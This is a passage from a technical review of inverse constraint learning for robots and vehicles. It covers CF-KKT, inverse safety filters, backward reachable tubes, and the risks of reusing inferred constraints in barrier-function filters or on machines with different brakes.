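The methods so far need a model or a simulator in which the learner can try forbidden behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced CF-KKT, which learns the dynamics from the safe demonstrations and then combines two kinds of evidence.

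The first comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. If a small change in behaviour would gain the expert more reward, some constraint must already be at its limit, and the change would violate it. For example, if a driver who gains from speed holds exactly 100 km/h, that speed is probably the boundary of some constraint. CF-KKT checks an approximate version of these conditions separately for each step, because the exact version, which links all the steps, made training unstable.

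The second kind of evidence is *counterfactuals*, imagined alternatives to what the expert did. The program takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, changes the actions at random and predicts the outcome with the learned dynamics. It adds an estimate of the reward after those steps, so that a short-term gain with bad consequences does not count as an improvement. If the alternative scores higher than the expert's behaviour, the program raises the average cost of the alternative's states.

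Zhang and colleagues prove that every better alternative contains a violation if the expert is optimal and both predictions are exact. With learned predictions on five simulated robots, between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected alternatives contained one. The violation may come late, so raising the average cost can also penalise the states before it. For a robot that had to stay in front of a certain position, none of the alternatives violated the constraint at the first step, and 83 per cent did at the last.

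#### Watching another robot's safety filter

*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two robots that carry an object together when only one knows where an obstacle is. That robot has a CBF safety filter. The other robot knows which action the first would have taken without the filter and observes the action it actually takes. The difference between the two actions gives the direction of the obstacle, and the CBF condition gives the distance.

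For example, suppose the first robot moves from 0 to 1 m along a line while its filter slows it down. The obstacle has a radius of 1 m and its centre is at θ. The function h is the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius, and the filter lets it fall by at most half in each step. Since the filter is active, h falls by exactly half:

(θ − 1)² − 1 = ½(θ² − 1).

The solutions are 0.27 and 3.73. Slowing down implies that the obstacle is ahead, so its centre is at 3.73 m. A single observation is enough only because the observer knows the obstacle's shape and size, the dynamics and the filter's settings.

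In 100 simulated runs with two robots and two or three obstacles, this method found 90 per cent of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001. A method that searched for an obstacle position that would reproduce the filtered action found 80 per cent, with an average error of 1.5, and inferred an average of 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per run. The new method's discovery rate fell to 19 per cent when the filter had no CBF and acted only at the obstacle's edge, because the evidence often came after the second robot had collided. Two real four-legged robots joined by a rope also used the method to get around an obstacle and through a gap.

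The table compares what the methods assume and return.

| Method | Knowledge of the system | Possible constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, 2018 | Model from which to sample better trajectories | Grid cells or a known formula | Set consistent with the demonstrations |
| Scobee and Sastry | Complete model with finitely many states | Listed states, actions and features | Most likely constraints, one at a time |
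| Kim and colleagues | Simulator | Formula or neural network | Cost function |
| Zhang and colleagues | None beyond the safe demonstrations | Formula or neural network | Cost function with its boundary at zero |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Dynamics, filter and intended action | Obstacle of known shape and size | Obstacle's position |

All but the last also need the reward. The last uses the intended action for a similar purpose, since it shows what the robot would have done without the constraint.

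### How well CF-KKT recovers constraints

When only one number in the constraint was unknown, Zhang and colleagues used a variant that solves an integer programme from a single demonstration. It estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one simulated robot but as −2.05 for another. They link the larger error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

The next test used four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape. The measure was again the overlap between the learned and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, and 0.379 for SMODICE, an adapted imitation method. When a planner used the learned constraints, the share of time it spent in truly unsafe places fell in every maze. In one maze, it fell from 17.4 per cent with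 ICSDICE to 4.2 per cent with CF-KKT.

The overlap scores show that CF-KKT locates obstacles better, but they do not measure how accurately it estimates their size. For every method, Zhang and colleagues counted the 15 per cent of positions with the highest cost as unsafe. They also measured overlap only at zero speed, where these vehicles can stay still and the backward reachable tube is no larger than the obstacle.

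The hardest test used five simulated robots with 11 to 27 state variables. Each result is the average number of steps per episode that violated the constraint, with episodes lasting up to 1,000 steps.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
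| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent. It did best on the ant's speed limit, where moving faster earns more reward and leads directly to a violation. It was less successful on the walker, although the walker has the same kind of constraint.

The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 recorded transitions from worse policies, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint classified as unsafe.

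### Does the constraint need its own learner?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the older problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL methods can also infer constraints. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the weight λ and the cost c affect the policy only through their product λc. If every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate, the learner can absorb λ into c. It then learns a single correction to the known reward and trains policies on r − c with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the inner step no longer involves a constrained problem.

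Their improved version keeps the cost of expert states near zero, estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets parts of those networks. On five simulated robots, it earned significantly more reward before the first violation than MECL, a standard method with a constrained inner step, by all four summary measures. It also had fewer episodes with violations by most measures. But results varied widely between training runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that IRL is always better.

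*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that building the constraint into the reward requires fewer samples than inferring a separate constraint, but the corrected reward may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Transferring a separate constraint largely avoids this problem.

For example, suppose a shortcut through cell B gains 3 points and the learned correction subtracts 5, so the policy avoids B. If the same shortcut gains 8 points in a new task, the policy crosses B for a net gain of 3. A constrained learner that treats the correction as a cost would instead raise the correction's weight to at least 1.6, so that the penalty cancels the gain.

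The two papers are therefore compatible. Yue and colleagues object to reusing the learned function as a fixed part of the reward. Hugessen and colleagues simplify how the function is learned, but they too recommend using it as a constraint in a new task, with a new weight. Their simplification is less suitable for several tasks at once, because each task may need its own weight for the shared cost.

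Papadopoulos and Vouros learn a policy directly instead of recovering a constraint. Their method limits the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states to that of similar demonstrated behaviour. This may be enough for a single task, but it leaves no separate constraint to inspect or reuse.

### Choosing the data and recognising failure

What the demonstrations cover matters more than how many there are. A few tasks that cross the space in different directions can rule out more false constraints than a thousand recordings of the same route. The rewards also need to give experts a reason to move towards places where a constraint might lie. One way to check the coverage is to leave a task out of training. If the learned constraint blocks that task's expert, the training tasks were too few or too similar.

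A learner with the wrong reward can mistake preferences for constraints. If a driver also cares about fuel but the learner's reward counts only time, the learner may infer from the driver's careful acceleration that hard acceleration is forbidden. Small errors in the reward can matter too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations by the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps. The KKT conditions depend on the slopes of the reward, which can be wrong even when its values are nearly right. Training the network to match the true slopes as well reduced violations to 67.0, but an engineer who knows those slopes has little need for a learned reward. Where possible, it is safer to test the reward in a setting without the constraint, as Scobee and Sastry did with the empty room. If the reward fails to predict the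 expert's behaviour there, the learner will wrongly attribute the same kind of error to constraints in other settings.

An expert who is far from optimal causes a similar error, because each needless detour looks like an attempt to avoid an obstacle. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, they no longer recovered the exact constraint, although the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and collected more reward. Poor demonstrations may therefore be good enough for learning a policy on the same task but not for learning a constraint to use elsewhere. Demonstrations can also violate the constraint. In one test by Hugessen and colleagues, 20 to 80 per cent of the recorded trajectories did so, and both IRL and MECL still learned policies with almost no violations.

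Finally, a threshold has to turn the cost into a set, and a cost that ranks states well can still give a useless set. Zhang and colleagues trained CF-KKT with each kind of evidence alone and counted how many recorded transitions the learned constraint accepted at a threshold of zero:

| Robot and constraint | Truly safe | KKT only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
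| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

Counterfactuals alone gave the best average ranking of safe and unsafe states but rejected every transition. The half-cheetah then avoided all constraint violations only because it barely moved, and its reward was −3, compared with 2,338 for the full method.

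Even with both kinds of evidence, a constraint can have a plausible acceptance rate and still accept the wrong states. For the ant with limited joint speeds, the learned cost ranked a random unsafe state above a random safe one only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

If the constraint rejects safe demonstrations held out from training, its threshold is too strict. These demonstrations contain no failures, so they cannot show that a threshold is too lenient.

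## What a constraint inferred from demonstrations represents

A driver who only wants to avoid hitting a wall also stays out of every state from which a crash is inevitable. Recordings of this driver contain neither crashes nor states that make one inevitable, so a program that infers a constraint from what the driver avoids may forbid more states than the driver's own rule does. Qadri and colleagues argue that the inferred constraint is the BRT, which includes both. For the car with b = 8, the learned constraint would then forbid p ≤ v²/16 instead of p ≤ 0.

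The argument analyses the game of Kim and colleagues, in which a program alternates between training a policy and training a constraint, because many other algorithms for inverse constraint learning (ICL) solve a version of the same problem. A lemma shows that safe behaviour is not enough to distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube (BRT), and a theorem shows that an ideal learner returns the BRT.

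### Constraints that lead to the same behaviour

The lemma compares two experts with the same objective. One avoids the failure set F and the other avoids the BRT. They have the same best policies because the two constraints allow exactly the same policies:

- A policy that never enters the BRT never enters F, because the BRT contains F.
- A policy that never enters F never enters the BRT either. From any state in the BRT, every policy leads to failure, including the one that the system is already following.

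The proof also works for any set G that contains F and lies inside the BRT. Avoiding the BRT implies avoiding G, which implies avoiding F, which implies avoiding the BRT. For the car, G could be the states with p ≤ v²/32. At 20 m/s, this set extends 12.5 m from the wall, but a driver who avoids it still has to start braking at least 25 m away at that speed, as does a driver who avoids F or the BRT.

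The proof does not depend on the objective, so recordings of more tasks cannot separate these constraints. They also do not show which rule the expert had in mind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the distance between cars on a motorway as an example of a constraint to infer. This distance must increase at high speed and in bad weather, so the rule already reflects how long a car needs to stop. A driver who follows the rule may drive exactly like one who only wants to avoid hitting the car in front.

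*Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) describes ICL as inherently ill-posed because several constraints can explain an expert's preferences equally well. The sets between F and the BRT are a particularly hard case because they cannot be distinguished under any reward.

The same reasoning explains why a perfect safety filter does not reduce the best achievable performance, as Oh and colleagues proved. It also qualifies Qadri and colleagues' suggestion that a learner that knows the BRT should need fewer samples because it has to search only the policies that satisfy the constraint. By their own lemma, a constraint to avoid F leaves the same policies to search. Any saving must come from earlier feedback, because a penalty for entering F arrives only once the system has failed.

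#### Disturbances and the end of the recording

When there are disturbances, the worst one can force a failure from any state in the BRT, whatever the policy, but a milder one may not. The lemma still holds if the expert must avoid F under every possible disturbance. If a disturbance could push this expert into the BRT, a further disturbance could cause a failure, so the expert's policy would not be safe. The lemma does not hold for an expert who only avoids failure under the disturbances that occur.

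The recordings must also run long enough. If a demonstration ends 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it contains no crash, but its last state is in the BRT. For a task that ends at a fixed time, the equivalent constraint is the BRT over the remaining time, and this set shrinks to F at the end.

### What an ideal learner returns

The lemma does not determine which of the indistinguishable sets a program will choose, but the theorem does for an idealised version of the game with one task and one round. The learner starts with a constraint that forbids nothing and trains a policy. It then looks for the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits.

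Both policies maximise expected reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how random their actions are. The entropy term adds −log q to the reward for an action taken with probability q, and this bonus grows without limit as q approaches zero. The best policy therefore gives a nonzero probability to every permitted action, which means every available action for the learner and every action that does not lead into the BRT for the expert.

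Let ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) be the densities with which the learner and the expert visit a state s. The program draws one state s_L from the learner and one state s_E from the expert, and chooses the constraint c that maximises the average of

log σ(c(s_L) − c(s_E)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is a guessing game. Given two states x and y, one from each source, σ(c(x) − c(y)) is the program's estimate of the probability that x came from the learner. The true probability is

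ρ_L(x)ρ_E(y) / [ρ_L(x)ρ_E(y) + ρ_L(y)ρ_E(x)].

The average logarithm is highest when the estimate equals the true probability. Solving for the difference in scores gives

c(x) − c(y) = log[ρ_L(x)/ρ_E(x)] − log[ρ_L(y)/ρ_E(y)],

so the best score for each state is

c(s) = log[ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)],

plus a constant that is the same for every state.

This score is finite at states that both policies visit, and +∞ exactly at states that the learner visits and the expert never does. Qadri and colleagues define the learned unsafe set as the states where the score is +∞. Now suppose that the learner visits every state and the expert visits exactly the states outside the BRT. The states that only the learner visits are then exactly those in the BRT, so the learned unsafe set is the BRT, which completes the proof.

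#### The car on whole numbers

The car from the grid example shows the result and what it depends on. In each step, the car holds its speed or cuts it by 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its resulting speed. Suppose every run starts at (7, 3), seven cells from the wall at speed 3. The learner holds or brakes with equal probability. The expert does the same when both choices are safe and otherwise takes the safe one. The table gives the probability that each visits a given state during a run. If all runs have the same length, the ratio of these probabilities equals the ratio of the densities.

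| State (p, v) | Learner | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (2, 2), safe | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| (1, 3), doomed | 1/4 | 0 | +∞ |
| (1, 2), doomed | 1/8 | 0 | +∞ |
| (0, 2), failed | 1/8 | 0 | +∞ |
| (3, 3), doomed | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| (6, 1), safe | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The score does not distinguish the doomed states from the failed one, as the theorem predicts. But neither driver reaches (3, 3) or (6, 1) from this start, so the data contain no information about those states. Adding runs that start at (5, 3) and (6, 3) would bring the learner to all four doomed states.

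Under the theorem's assumptions, a second round would change nothing. The learner would maximise the expert's objective while avoiding the BRT instead of F, and by the lemma it would arrive at the expert's policy.

#### Why the largest set wins

The demonstrations fit every set between F and the BRT, and the learner returns the largest of them because it penalises everything it does that the expert does not. A method with a different preference can return a smaller set. Scobee and Sastry's program removes every action that leads to a dead end before it scores a candidate obstacle, so adding the rest of the obstacle's tube leaves the score unchanged. The theorem therefore does not apply to every method of constraint inference.

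The theorem also modifies the game slightly. Kim and colleagues choose the constraint that maximises the difference in total cost between the learner and the expert, minus a stabilising penalty. Without the penalty, and with costs between −1 and 1, the best constraint assigns 1 to every state that the learner visits more often than the expert does, even states that the expert visits regularly. Comparing pairs of states avoids this problem, because the score becomes infinite only if the expert never visits a state.

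### When the learned set is not the tube

A policy's *support* is the set of states it visits with nonzero probability. With unlimited data, the learned unsafe set is the learner's support minus the expert's. If the learner visits every state, the learned unsafe set is the complement of the expert's support.

If the expert stays safe forever, the complement of the expert's support contains the whole BRT, at least for the disturbances the expert encountered, and may be larger. The support contains no failure states and the expert never leaves it, so it is a valid safe set and lies inside the true safe set.

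The braking car example shows how much the learned set depends on the expert. The table gives the closest each driver gets to the wall while still travelling at 20 m/s. If the learner visits every state, this distance is also the edge of the learned set at that speed.

| Driver of the car with b = 8 | Edge of learned set at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Brakes as late as possible on a dry road | 25 m |
| Brakes from 28 m on a dry road | 28 m |
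| Allows for ice that weakens the brakes by 2 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| Never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 50 m |

#### Disturbances that did not occur

Suppose an engineer wants a constraint that accounts for the worst ice, so the BRT extends to 33.3 m at 20 m/s. The driver who brakes from 28 m on a dry road stops 3 m from the wall, but enters this worst-case BRT and leaves it only after slowing to 12 m/s, 12 m from the wall. All of these states appear in a safe demonstration, so the learned constraint accepts them, even though a car that started braking from 28 m on the worst ice would crash.

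The learned set therefore reflects the disturbances that occurred, unless the expert also prepared for worse ones. Selecting the recordings can hide the effect of worse disturbances. If the same driver sometimes meets the worst ice and someone discards the runs that end in a crash, the remaining recordings show only safe stops from 28 m.

#### Safe states that the expert never visits

A driver in a hurry who always holds 20 m/s until 28 m from the wall and then brakes fully produces the same recording every time. This driver is never 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, although a car in that state needs only 6.25 m to stop. A learner that brakes at random visits that state, so the state's score is infinite and the learned set includes it.

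The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the expert has some chance of taking each safe action. Skilled people rarely do this. Using several tasks can partly make up for the missing randomness, as in the maze of Kim and colleagues, because a new task never shrinks the expert's combined support and may enlarge it, bringing the learned set closer to the BRT.

#### A cautious expert

The driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² produces the constraint p ≤ v²/8. A perfect driver in a car with half the braking power would produce the same constraint, so we cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the limit lies in the car or in the driver.

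Knowing the reward does not help here. If the reward favours an early arrival, braking later would have earned more, so ICL infers a constraint to explain the missed reward. The learned set is then the BRT for a restricted range of controls. It is safe to use on the same car, but it forbids the 25 m between the true limit and the point where the driver usually brakes.

#### Doomed states that the learner never visits

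The errors described so far, apart from those due to disturbances, make the constraint too cautious. The constraint becomes too permissive if the learner fails to explore part of the BRT. In the whole-number example, the doomed state (3, 3) has no score because no trajectory visits it. A neural network would still give that state a score, but the score would depend on how the network extrapolates from other states.

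Practical learners have this problem more often than ideal ones. A learner with a strong reward for reaching its goal may concentrate on a few fast routes and leave other approaches to the obstacle unexplored. Later rounds add new policies to the comparison, but these must obey the constraint found so far, so they are less likely to enter its unsafe region.

#### Finite data

A state's absence from a finite set of recordings does not prove that the expert avoids it. If an expert passes through some region in 1 per cent of runs, 150 independent recordings miss it with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22 per cent. For a region that the expert enters in one run in a thousand, the probability is 86 per cent. Late braking is often this rare, so the missing states tend to lie close to the boundary of the BRT.

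A network fills some of these gaps because it gives similar scores to neighbouring states. The same smoothing blurs the boundary, where safe and doomed states are neighbours. Its outputs are also finite, so someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose the network learns by least squares to output 1 for the learner's states and −1 for the expert's, with equal numbers of each. The best output is then

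(ρ_L − ρ_E) / (ρ_L + ρ_E),

which equals 1 where the expert never goes. A threshold of 0.6 marks every state that the learner visits more than four times as often as the expert. Some of these are states that the expert did visit and left safely.

These errors carry over to any method that treats the inferred constraint as ground truth. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the inferred constraint to label the trajectories that train a barrier function.

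### The Dubins-car experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested their claim on a simulated car with a position and a heading. It had to drive from a start to a goal without entering a circle of radius 1. Unlike the usual Dubins car, it could change its speed. It moved forwards at 0.6 plus a control v and turned at a rate ω, and a disturbance could push it by up to 0.6 along each of the two position axes. There were two versions:

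| Version | Range of v | Resulting speed | Range of ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.9 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Non-agile | −0.7 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.3 | −0.7 to 0.7 |

These limits have a large effect on the BRT. The strongest disturbance pushes diagonally at about 0.85. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to back away despite that push. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away instead, and a quarter turn takes it 2.2 seconds, compared with about one second for the agile car.

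For each version, a reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the obstacle's position trained an expert policy, which supplied about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. Kim and colleagues' multi-task method learned a constraint from these demonstrations alone. It used a three-layer network with outputs between −1 and 1 and penalized violations during policy training with a large negative reward. For comparison, the hj_reachability solver computed the true BRTs on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

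In the plots, the regions where the learned constraint exceeds 0.6 resemble the true BRTs, and both are larger for the non-agile car. The obstacle was the same for both cars, so a method that recovered the failure set would have returned the same region for each. The difference in size is the experiment's best evidence that the learned constraint depends on the dynamics.

The backward reachable tube (BRT) is larger for the non-agile car, but so is the set of states the expert never visits, because an expert with weak controls keeps further from the obstacle. A larger inferred constraint for that car therefore does not show which of the two was learned. Demonstrations from a deliberately cautious expert in the agile car would distinguish them, because the BRT would stay the same while the set of unvisited states would grow.

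The comparison with the solver is further complicated because the solver assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error adapts to the disturbances its simulator generates. Unless the simulator also generated the worst ones, the expert could safely enter part of the reference tube, like the driver who brakes from 28 m. A lower threshold would also have given a larger learned region.

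#### Which set the scores refer to

The paper also reports classification scores but describes them inconsistently. The caption describes them as a comparison of the learned unsafe set with the true failure set, which is the circle, but the text uses them as evidence that the learned set approximates the BRT.

The difference matters for the non-agile car. A perfect copy of its BRT would contain the whole circle, so it would miss no failure state, but it would also contain many states outside the circle, which a comparison with the failure set would count as false alarms. If the caption is right, a near-perfect score for this car would be evidence against the paper's claim. Scores against both sets would settle whether the claim holds, because the learned constraint should match the BRT clearly better than it matches the circle. Without those scores, the evidence for a close match is mainly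 the plots.

Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the tasks to 150 because the method trains a complete policy for each. This explanation fits the theory, since safe states that no expert visits are the most likely to end up in the learned set.

### Why earlier tests did not reveal the difference

Much of the earlier research on ICL used agile systems, whose BRT is hardly larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues argue that this made ICL appear to recover the failure set itself. At 2 m/s, for example, the BRT of the car with b = 8 extends only 25 cm from the wall, so a learned constraint with an error of half a metre could match either set.

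The choice of measurement can also hide the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap only at zero speed, so their maze results cannot show whether the learned constraint grows with speed.

The inferred constraint also depends on its inputs. If a program may use only the car's position, it compares how often the learner and the expert occupy each position, regardless of speed. A driver who sometimes creeps up to the wall occupies every distance greater than zero, so only p ≤ 0 gets an infinite score. The position-only constraint therefore recovers the failure set, although a constraint on both position and speed can recover the BRT from the same driver. The position-only constraint is closer to the driver's rule but does not identify when a car is moving too fast to stop.

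### Is the tube like a value function?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a common reason for learning a reward is that it transfers to other problems. Qadri and colleagues therefore find it somewhat surprising that the constraint from ICL depends on the dynamics. Learning this constraint resembles learning a value function instead of a reward, because the BRT, like a value function, depends on what can happen next, while the failure set, like a reward, depends only on the current state or action.

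The resemblance is exact for the safety value function V, because the sign of V indicates whether a state is in the BRT, just as the sign of the margin g indicates whether it is in the failure set.

In the whole-number example, ICL's finite scores reflect how often the two drivers pass through a state, which depends on where they start and what they are trying to do. These scores are therefore not safety values. The states (4, 3) and (2, 2) both have a safety value of 1, but their scores are 0 and −0.69. A filter should not use the scores to measure distance from danger.

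There is another difference. Someone who knows the dynamics and the exact optimal action values Q of an ordinary task can calculate the reward:

r(s, u) = Q(s, u) − γ max_u′ Q(s′, u′).

No formula can recover the failure set F from its BRT, because every set between F and the BRT has the same BRT. Even knowing V exactly would not be enough. In the recursion V(s) = min{g(s), max_u V(s′)}, a state whose lowest margin lies in the future takes its value from the next state, so V(s) gives only a lower bound on the present margin g(s).

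The BRT is easier to reuse across tasks than an ordinary value function, which changes whenever the reward does. The BRT depends only on the failure set, the dynamics and the disturbances, so one BRT can serve every task on the same machine. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that constraints transfer more safely than reward corrections.

The contrast between rewards and constraints is also less sharp when both are learned from the raw state, because either could then encode the dynamics. Qadri and colleagues point out that arguments that rewards transfer often assume the reward depends on features unrelated to the dynamics, while their own constraint used the raw state. A penalty learned from the braking car's distance and speed, for example, could encode that car's stopping distance, whether we call the penalty a cost or a negative reward.

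## Reusing an inferred constraint in a filter or on another system

An inferred constraint depends on the machine used in the demonstrations, so it is easiest to reuse on that machine. If the constraint approximates the BRT, engineers can build a safety filter from it without another reachability computation. On a machine with different brakes, the same constraint can be too restrictive or allow a crash.

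### Training a barrier function on inferred labels

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, turn an inferred constraint into a control barrier function (CBF). They start with the dynamics, safe demonstrations and a *reference controller*, which heads for the goal and ignores safety. The method then repeats four steps:

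1. Run the reference controller through the current filter, which at first changes nothing. Train a constraint network to output 1 for the states this produces and −1 for the expert's states.
2. Simulate the reference controller without a filter from random starting states. Label a state unsafe if the constraint network's output is at least δ, and safe otherwise.
3. Train a second network to be positive at the safe states and negative at the unsafe ones. At steps that lead from one safe state to another, also train it to satisfy the CBF inequality, which limits how fast its value may fall.
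4. Use this second network as the new filter.

To save time, most of the experiments train the barrier function only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the program checks a grid of controls for those that do not immediately violate the constraint, then picks the one closest to the reference controller's choice.

The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on true labels, which came from the barrier function that kept the expert safe. All figures are percentages of runs.

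| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a plane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai call the two versions comparable in their abstract. That is fair for the pendulum and roughly fair for the car, but the quadrotor collided 11 times as often with inferred labels. The quadrotor starts near the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and has to right itself before hitting it. Part of the gap comes from the shortcut. When Yang and Sibai trained the barrier function in every round, collisions fell to 9.3 per cent and successes rose to 87.6 per cent, but training took ten minutes longer.

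Training a barrier function still led to fewer collisions than using the learned constraint directly. With a filter that checked only whether the next state violated the constraint, the quadrotor collided in 32.1 per cent of runs, or 24.2 per cent with a finer grid of controls. It collided in 66 and 75 per cent of runs with two earlier methods, which learn a barrier function from demonstrations without inferring a constraint from the reference controller's behaviour. None of these filters is proven safe, because training enforces the CBF inequality only at sampled states.

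#### The threshold and the unvisited states

The labels depend on the threshold δ. Yang and Sibai used 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the car and 0.6 for the other two systems. With equal numbers of states from the filtered controller and the expert, an ideal network outputs 0.3 at states the controller visits 1.9 times as often as the expert, and 0.6 at states it visits four times as often. Lowering δ therefore labels more of the dangerous states unsafe, but also more of the safe ones.

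The paper describes performance as highly sensitive to this choice and recommends trying several values on validation data. If validation counts collisions, someone has to recognise them, even though the method is meant for cases where nobody has specified the failure set. Recognising failures in a few simulated runs may still be much easier than writing a rule for them.

A learned constraint can wrongly cover safe states that no expert visits, as it does for the point robot. The robot can stop instantly, so its BRT is just the circular obstacle. Every demonstration starts on one side of the obstacle and ends on the other, which concentrates the expert's states around it. The learned constraint correctly covers the obstacle, but it also covers open space further out. If the robot starts in that open space, a filter that uses this constraint may block it from moving through, although nothing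 is there.

Yang and Sibai point out that the inferred constraint also becomes more conservative if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety. The filtered controller then visits safe states that the expert does not, and these become part of the constraint. The reference controller therefore has to behave much as the expert would without any constraint.

### Moving the constraint to a car with different brakes

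Suppose the demonstrations come from an ideal driver of a car with b = 4, who brakes as late as possible. The learned constraint forbids states with p ≤ v²/8, which keeps a car at 20 m/s at least 50 m from the wall. A car with b = 8 that obeys this constraint is safe, but it has to start braking 25 m earlier than necessary, and every stop from 20 m/s takes 1.25 seconds longer. The constraint can also rule out tasks that the car could do. For example, it forbids being 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although a car with b = 8 could stop from there with 15 m to spare.

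Moving the constraint the other way is dangerous. A driver of the car with b = 8 produces the constraint p ≤ v²/16. If an engineer installs this as a last-moment filter on the car with b = 4, the filter starts braking 25 m from the wall. At the wall, the square of the speed is still

v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200,

so the car hits it at about 14 m/s. A smoother filter only softens the crash. A CBF with κ = 1 built from the same constraint starts braking at 45 m, but even full braking from there leaves a speed of 6 m/s at the wall.

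The "other system" may be the same car in different conditions. If the demonstrations come from a dry road, where the maximum deceleration is 8 m/s², and ice later reduces it to 6 m/s², a filter that brakes 25 m from the wall lets the car hit it at 10 m/s.

#### Planning with the real brakes

The constraint from the strong car works on the weak one if a planner uses the weak car's real dynamics and looks far enough ahead. The planner must stay out of the region p ≤ v²/16. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the weak car is 5 m outside this region. Under full braking, it travels 10 m and slows to 17.9 m/s. It is then 20 m from the wall, on the region's boundary for that speed, so the planner has to reject the original state.

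The same calculation works for any starting distance p₀ and speed v₀. Under full braking at 4 m/s², p − v²/16 keeps falling until the car stops, when it equals p₀ − v₀²/8. The car therefore stays out of the learned region only if p₀ > v₀²/8. At 20 m/s, planning with the learned constraint gives the weak car's true limit of 50 m, although the constraint alone gives only half that distance.

The table gives the edge of each set at 20 m/s.

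| Demonstrations from | Reused on | Learned edge | Edge after recomputing | Edge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 8 | b = 8 | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| b = 4 | b = 8 | 50 m | 50 m | 25 m |
| b = 8 | b = 4 | 25 m | 50 m | 50 m |

### Why recomputing repairs only one direction

Write BRT_a(G) for the infinite-horizon BRT of machine a when G is the set it has to avoid. Reusing a constraint from machine b on machine a, with proper planning, means avoiding BRT_a(BRT_b(F)), where F is the original failure set. Three properties determine how this compares with BRT_a(F), the set that machine a really needs to avoid:

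- BRT_a(G) always contains G.
- If H contains G, then BRT_a(H) contains BRT_a(G).
- Applying the operator twice changes nothing, so BRT_a(BRT_a(G)) = BRT_a(G). A machine that cannot avoid states of inevitable failure cannot avoid the failure either.

BRT_b(F) contains F, so by the second property the recomputed set always contains BRT_a(F). An exact constraint is therefore safe to move to any machine, as long as someone recomputes the BRT.

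Now let a be the weak car and b the strong one, so that BRT_b(F) lies inside BRT_a(F). By the second and third properties, the recomputed set BRT_a(BRT_b(F)) lies inside BRT_a(BRT_a(F)), which is BRT_a(F). It also contains BRT_a(F), so recomputing the weak car's tube from the strong car's tube gives the weak car's own tube.

This contradicts Qadri and colleagues, who consider the same operator and argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one makes the new machine avoid states from which it could stay safe. The recomputed set does contain the new machine's BRT, as they say, but it contains no other states. Their own lemma gives the same result, because the moderately agile machine's BRT lies between the failure set and the less agile machine's BRT, and avoiding any set between those two allows the same policies.

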